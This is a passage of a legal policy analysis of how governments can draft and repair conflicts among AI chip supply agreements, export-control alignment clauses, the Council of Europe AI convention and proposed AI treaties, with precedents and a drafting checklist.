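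The subscribers will struggle to win with public statements alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Executives may all favour slower development because they have read the same evidence. American law also generally protects companies that jointly lobby the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. Evidence that the companies had privately agreed on release dates would make the case much stronger.

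If such an agreement existed, a good motive would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, it held that informal approval by officials does not protect companies either. Trump's signature on the accord therefore gives the six companies no immunity.

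Altman is right about most of what the pledges require. A company acting alone can hire an auditor, monitor its models and shut one down. Competitors can usually share methods for testing models or warn one another about an attack, if they leave out prices, customers and product plans. Amodei's request makes more sense for a joint pause, in which each company would hold back a model only if the others did. Such an agreement is the most likely to break the law, but it could protect the public better than a pause by one company, which would lose customers to its rivals.

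Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would suit the meetings on standards. The Justice Department already lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. But its answer does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September suit, and they can claim three times their losses. Congress could protect a joint pause from such suits by passing an exemption. Without one, companies would be wise to agree only on how to test their models and let each developer decide alone when to release or withdraw its own.

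## Preventing conflicts by drafting and repairing those found

A government can prevent many conflicts by adding a sentence or two to an agreement while it is still a draft. After signature, most changes need a partner's consent, and the partner can ask for something in return. Drafters can choose from several standard conflict clauses, but none covers every case.

### What conflict clauses can and cannot do

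A "subject to" clause in one treaty lets another treaty prevail over it. Under Article 104 of the 1992 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), trade obligations in a short list of environmental treaties, including those on endangered species and the ozone layer, prevailed over NAFTA's rules. The weakness was that a treaty not on the list had no priority until all three governments agreed to add it. In a chip agreement, a "subject to" clause could give away too much. If A's supply treaty with C is subject to A's alignment clause with B, C has accepted every restriction that B may add later. To avoid this, C should ask for the words "as in force on the date of signature".

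A priority clause, by contrast, makes its own treaty prevail over others. Under Article 311, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea prevails over the four 1958 conventions on the sea, but only "as between States Parties". The United States joined the 1958 conventions but not the 1982 one, so the older conventions still govern its treaty relations with Britain, which has joined both.

"Without prejudice" clauses preserve other agreements, but may not settle which duty a state should perform. Negotiators of the 2000 Cartagena Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms, wrote in its preamble that it did not change the parties' rights and duties under existing agreements. They added that this was not intended to subordinate the protocol to those agreements. Exporters could cite the first statement to rely on existing trade agreements, while importers could cite the second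 to rely on the protocol.

Governments can also declare that no conflict exists, or promise not to create one. In Article 8 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, each member declares that none of its existing commitments conflicts with the treaty and promises not to make any that would. But Britain had promised the Soviet Union in 1942 not to join any coalition directed against it, and France had made a similar promise in 1944. Days before the signing, Moscow protested that the new alliance broke both promises. The allies replied that it was purely defensive. Article 8 could not settle the argument, because the Soviet Union had never accepted it and the two sides disagreed about what counted as a conflict. Moscow annulled both older treaties in 1955.

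The US-Mexico-Canada agreement has a milder version of the promise not to sign. A member must give three months' notice before starting free-trade talks with a "non-market" country, and if that member concludes a deal, the other two may replace the agreement with one between themselves. This discourages the second agreement without forbidding it.

A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that is not party to it, so no clause in A's treaty with C can release A from its promise to B. A also needs B's signature, perhaps on a one-page letter accepting the deliveries to C.

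In its 2006 conclusions, the International Law Commission advises drafters to make conflict clauses as clear and specific as possible, direct them at particular provisions, and link them to a way of settling disputes. Many drafters prefer a general clause because it lets them avoid arguing about which promise matters more, but they may then have that argument later, when chips are already in transit.

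### Article 27 of the AI convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force, has two conflict clauses in Article 27. The first lets parties that have "already concluded" an agreement on the same matters keep applying it, as long as they do so consistently with the convention's object and purpose. The same rule applies to parties that have "otherwise established relations" on these matters, a phrase that could cover non-binding cooperation between safety institutes.

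Suppose A and B agreed in 2024 not to test each other's AI products before sale, and both later join the convention. Article 16 requires testing before first use "where appropriate". A and B could keep their agreement for a spelling checker but would have trouble defending it for software that decides who receives welfare payments. If they had signed the agreement after joining, the first clause would not cover it, and the general rules on side agreements would apply.

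Two other articles protect existing rights but would do little to preserve a promise to supply chips. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), Article 21 is meant to let the convention coexist with other human rights instruments, and Article 22 preserves laws and treaties that give people more protection than the convention does.

A government should look for conflicts before it ratifies, because it will have few ways to fix them afterwards. The convention allows only one reservation, for federal states, so a government cannot use a reservation to exclude a duty that conflicts with its other commitments. Amendments need every party's acceptance. Parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic power to decide. A party can leave, but its withdrawal takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month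 wait.

The second clause in Article 27 is a *disconnection clause*, which requires EU members to apply EU rules in their relations with one another. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Study Group on Fragmentation of International Law* (2005) found three types. Under a 1989 convention on cross-border television, members applied European rules to one another instead of the convention's wherever a European rule existed. A 2003 protocol on industrial accidents replaced only two of its articles this way, and a 1995 convention on stolen cultural objects let members choose whether to replace its rules.

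Some members of the study group thought the spread of such clauses was harmful and that the clauses might be illegal. Others answered that the parties had consented to them, and this is the better legal argument. The group agreed that the clauses could make a treaty less coherent and should not defeat its purpose. It was less worried where the separate rules covered technical details or gave people better protection.

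Article 27 is fairly cautious by this standard. EU members apply EU rules among themselves, but they must respect the convention's object and purpose and apply it in full with other parties. France and Germany would use the AI Act between themselves, while Britain, if it ratified, could hold France to the convention. The clause also covers other parties to the extent that EU rules bind them, which could include Norway. The Commission's proposal for the EU to join includes an article on implementing the convention exclusively through EU law, chiefly the AI Act (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, 2025).

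The clause is also a dynamic reference, so if the EU weakened the AI Act, the rules between France and Germany would change too. Only the object-and-purpose condition would limit this, and lawyers could disagree for years about what it requires.

### Rewriting an alignment clause

Suppose B's first draft reads: "State A shall apply the same export controls on AI chips as State B." A already owes C 20,000 servers a year until 2032. A's negotiators could propose four changes:

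| Change | New wording | Cost to State B |
|---|---|---|
| Dated list | "State A shall apply the controls in Annex 1, as they stood in State B on 1 January 2027." | New chips and newly restricted buyers are outside the clause until somebody updates the annex |
| Notice | "State B may add to Annex 1 by written notice. An addition binds State A after 90 days, unless State A objects within 60." | Buyers have three months to stock up, and A can refuse |
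| Earlier commitments | "Annex 1 does not apply to deliveries listed in Annex 2, up to the quantity and date stated there. State B shall not refuse licences for those deliveries because of a later addition to its controls." | Chips may reach a buyer that B has since restricted, and B loses some control over its own licences |
| Review | "The parties shall review both annexes every six months, and within 14 days of a request. If they cannot agree within 60 days, either may suspend this article on 30 days' notice." | B cannot be sure the clause will last |

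Suppose B adds C to its restricted list on 1 March 2028 and notifies A the same day. A has until 30 April to object. If it does not, it must restrict sales to C from 30 May, but it can still sell C the 20,000 servers a year because they are in Annex 2. If C orders another 5,000, A must refuse them.

Drafters can easily forget the second sentence of the exception. If they left it out, A could deliver the servers without breaching the alignment clause, but B could still block the delivery by refusing a re-export licence. B's negotiators would also have to check that their own licensing agency can keep the promise in that sentence.

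The changes have drawbacks for A too. It has to show B what it has promised C, and C may have asked for secrecy. B will probably also want something in return, such as a report on every delivery or the right to inspect C's data centre.

B is likely to resist the dated list most, because it wants the clause to cover chips not yet designed. A should therefore ask first for the exception, which limits B's risk to a known number of servers and removes the contradiction A already knows about. If B accepts nothing else, A should at least seek notice, so that it can warn C and look for another supplier. Malaysia's promise to align with all American export controls contains none of these four protections.

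### Repair options, from cheapest to dearest

If A has already signed both agreements, it can repair either one. It usually needs consent from only one partner, either B to loosen the alignment clause or C to reduce the delivery. A should find out what each would want in return before choosing. The repairs below are in their usual order of difficulty, though leaving a treaty that nobody uses may be easier than amending it.

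| Option | Who must consent | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed interpretation | All parties to that treaty | The words must allow the reading |
| Side letter | The parties that sign it | It cannot reduce other parties' rights |
| Waiver | The partner giving up the right, or an organisation's members under their voting rule | It usually covers one case or a fixed period |
| Amendment | Both parties to a two-party treaty; otherwise as the treaty provides | Parliaments may have to approve it |
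| Suspension | All parties, unless the treaty or a partner's material breach allows it | The duties may return |
| Termination with notice | Nobody, if the treaty allows exit | Some duties may continue afterwards |
| Breach with compensation | Nobody | A court or an angry partner may set the price |

An agreed interpretation settles what an existing promise means, so the parties need not make a new one. In 2001 the three NAFTA governments issued a joint note narrowing the "fair and equitable treatment" they owed foreign investors. In 2002 an arbitral tribunal hearing the American company Pope & Talbot's claim against Canada remarked that the note looked more like an amendment, but still applied it. A and B could agree that "AI chips" means chips above a certain performance, but they could not plausibly interpret "the same controls" to allow different controls for C.

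A side letter can add terms that can't be reached by interpreting the existing agreement. When New Zealand joined the Trans-Pacific agreement in 2018, it signed side letters with five other members that excluded or limited investors' right to sue their host government. This worked because the letters affected only the countries that signed them.

The best precedent for a waiver is the one WTO members granted for rough diamonds. From 2003, the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel armies from selling rough diamonds, required its members to refuse to trade them with countries outside the scheme. This risked breaching WTO rules against such restrictions, so WTO members granted a waiver that May, backdated it to January, and have renewed it several times. For A, a waiver might be a letter from B allowing the 2029 deliveries to C. The waiver would expire, so A would have to ask again for 2030.

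Amendment is the safest repair for a permanent conflict, but it reopens the text, so B may raise other complaints. Suspension suits a temporary problem, such as a year when chips are scarce. A notice of termination may be slow to take full effect. Investment treaties, for example, often protect existing investments for ten years or more after the treaty ends. Termination also doesn't cancel claims for earlier breaches.

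Breach is the last resort because A loses control of the cost. A may still choose it if neither partner will compromise. It should then tell the disappointed partner early, since C can limit its losses only if it knows the servers are not coming. A should also offer C money or a substitute.

### How slowly governments repair old treaties

International law generally does not require a state to remove a conflict between its treaties, but EU law does. Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) covers agreements that a member state made with outside countries before 1958 or before it joined. EU law does not affect those countries' rights under the agreements, but the member state must take "all appropriate steps" to eliminate any incompatibility with EU law.

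When Austria and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, they already had investment treaties that guaranteed foreign investors the free transfer of money. Austria's partners included China, Malaysia and Russia. But EU law let the Council, which represents the member governments, restrict movements of capital to and from outside countries, for example to impose sanctions. The European Commission began proceedings in 2004. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against both countries on 3 March 2009 and against Finland, on similar grounds, that November.

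The EU had not imposed any restriction that the treaties would have blocked. The Court still found the treaties incompatible with EU law because the Council had to be able to act immediately, and they had no exception allowing this. Austria and Sweden could not rely on renegotiating when the need arose, since talks would take too long. The Court also considered it too uncertain whether the two countries could suspend or leave the treaties in time.

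On this reasoning, A's promise to C would conflict with its alignment clause from the day A signed, even if B had not yet restricted C. General treaty law does not go that far, but planning on this basis is sensible because A has much more time to negotiate before B changes its list than after.

The judgments could not change the treaties, because China and Malaysia had no duty to help Austria comply with EU law. In 2012, seventeen years after Austria and Sweden joined, the EU adopted a regulation that generally let members keep such treaties, under the Commission's supervision, until the EU replaced them with its own.

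A member state may have to leave a treaty if talks fail. In 2000 the Court ruled against Portugal over old shipping agreements, including one with Yugoslavia. Portugal blamed the delay on the political situation there, but the Court rejected this excuse because Portugal could have ended the agreement.

These cases are good evidence that repair can be slow even with a legal duty and a court. They are weaker evidence about how long it would take to repair a chip agreement, because Austria and Sweden denied that there was a conflict and no payment depended on the outcome. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft, which both had something to trade and money at stake, changed their contract two months after OpenAI announced its deal with Amazon.

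### A treaty that allows chip sales only between its parties

Some proposals for a global AI treaty would conflict with existing supply agreements. One draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Article VI of the draft would let parties sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to one another.

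If A joined and C did not, A would be obliged to its treaty partners to refuse C the 20,000 servers a year it had promised. The notes on Article VI do not address existing promises to non-parties. Unless another article dealt with them, A would remain responsible to C.

The notes give two main reasons for the restriction. Inspectors could monitor chips in treaty countries, while chips sold to other countries might be used to train a dangerous model undetected. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join. This is plausible because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them.

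The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Parties would normally approve chip sales to one another, but there would be no presumption of approval for equipment sales. A chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, build factories, leave and keep making chips. A supplier that had promised a partner a whole chip factory would therefore face a harder conflict than one that had promised servers.

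The draft also allows a repair, because it would not by itself stop non-parties from renting monitored chips in a treaty country. A could offer C remote computing power instead of the servers, and C might accept if it mainly wanted to train models rather than own hardware. The notes suggest that parties could ban such rentals if necessary, which would remove this option.

One objection is that the monitoring may not be ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 technical ways to monitor chips, verify their use or enforce limits. The least mature were those a treaty would most need, such as counters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training from power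 and network data with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their work.

This weakens the case for cutting off C at once, because selling only to parties would not guarantee that they used their chips safely, but it does not defeat the proposal. The draft starts by monitoring factories, which are few and large. Ansari warns that chip production may become less concentrated while engineers develop better tools, so waiting for perfect verification could mean missing the period when a treaty is practical.

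A WTO member outside the treaty that lost its chip supply could complain of an unlawful export restriction, so the treaty's parties would need a waiver like the one for the diamond scheme or a convincing security defence. A country that refused to join might also spend more on making its own chips, which inspectors would never see.

Drafters have handled similar problems with a transition period. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but it let members keep trading one class of chemicals with non-members until April 2000. This gave buyers and sellers three years to finish contracts or find alternatives.

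An exemption for existing contracts can also lead to disputes over what it covers. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control group, agreed not to supply most countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, but it exempted existing agreements. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept such inspections. China argued that an older agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors, and the United States disagreed. A chip treaty should therefore exempt only listed deliveries, with quantities and end dates, and not "existing cooperation" in general.

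For example, each party could have 60 days after joining to publish its supply promises to non-parties. It could complete those deliveries for two years if the buyer gave inspectors access to the chips. However, some chips would still leave the treaty area, and A would remain liable to C for any servers due after the two years unless C agreed to release it.

Other proposals would create different conflicts. Scholefield and colleagues describe several whose computing thresholds would change over time, in one case with a review at least once a year, which makes these thresholds dynamic references. If the parties lowered such a threshold, a data centre that had been free to train a customer's model might then need permission.

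Two of the proposals would each reserve the largest models for a different international laboratory, with one setting the threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> operations and the other at 10<sup>24</sup>. A state that joined both could comply by allowing no such models at all, so Jenks would find no conflict. But neither laboratory could then work in that state. The drafters would have to decide which laboratory took priority, or merge the two.

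### Checklist

**Before signing**

1. List every existing promise on the same chips, models, data or inspectors, including unpublished ones.
2. Record which promises are binding, on whom, and from what date.
3. Compare all the texts together, and add up the quantities promised for each year.
4. Check national law, licences and the partner's power to change them.
5. Ask the partner in writing whether it knows of any agreement that would prevent performance.

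**In the text**

6. Name the earlier agreements and say which provisions prevail. If a state outside the agreement would lose something, get its signature too.
7. Attach a dated copy of any foreign rule, with notice before it changes.
8. List protected deliveries by quantity and end date.
9. Set out who decides disputes, how either side can leave, and what it owes if it does.

**After signing**

10. Give one office the complete inventory and the authority to hold up a new agreement.
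11. If a conflict appears, tell the affected partners and start with the cheapest repair that would fully resolve it.

**Review the inventory again when**

- a partner proposes or publishes a change to its export controls;
- the state signs, ratifies or leaves any agreement on chips or AI safety, or one enters into force;
- a treaty body changes a computing threshold;
- expected chip supplies fall below the total promised;
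- the state offers someone better terms than it gives a most-favoured partner;
- a court or partner government announces a new reading of an agreement;
- an exemption, waiver or truce has 90 days left, which for G42's chip exemption will be on 6 January 2027.
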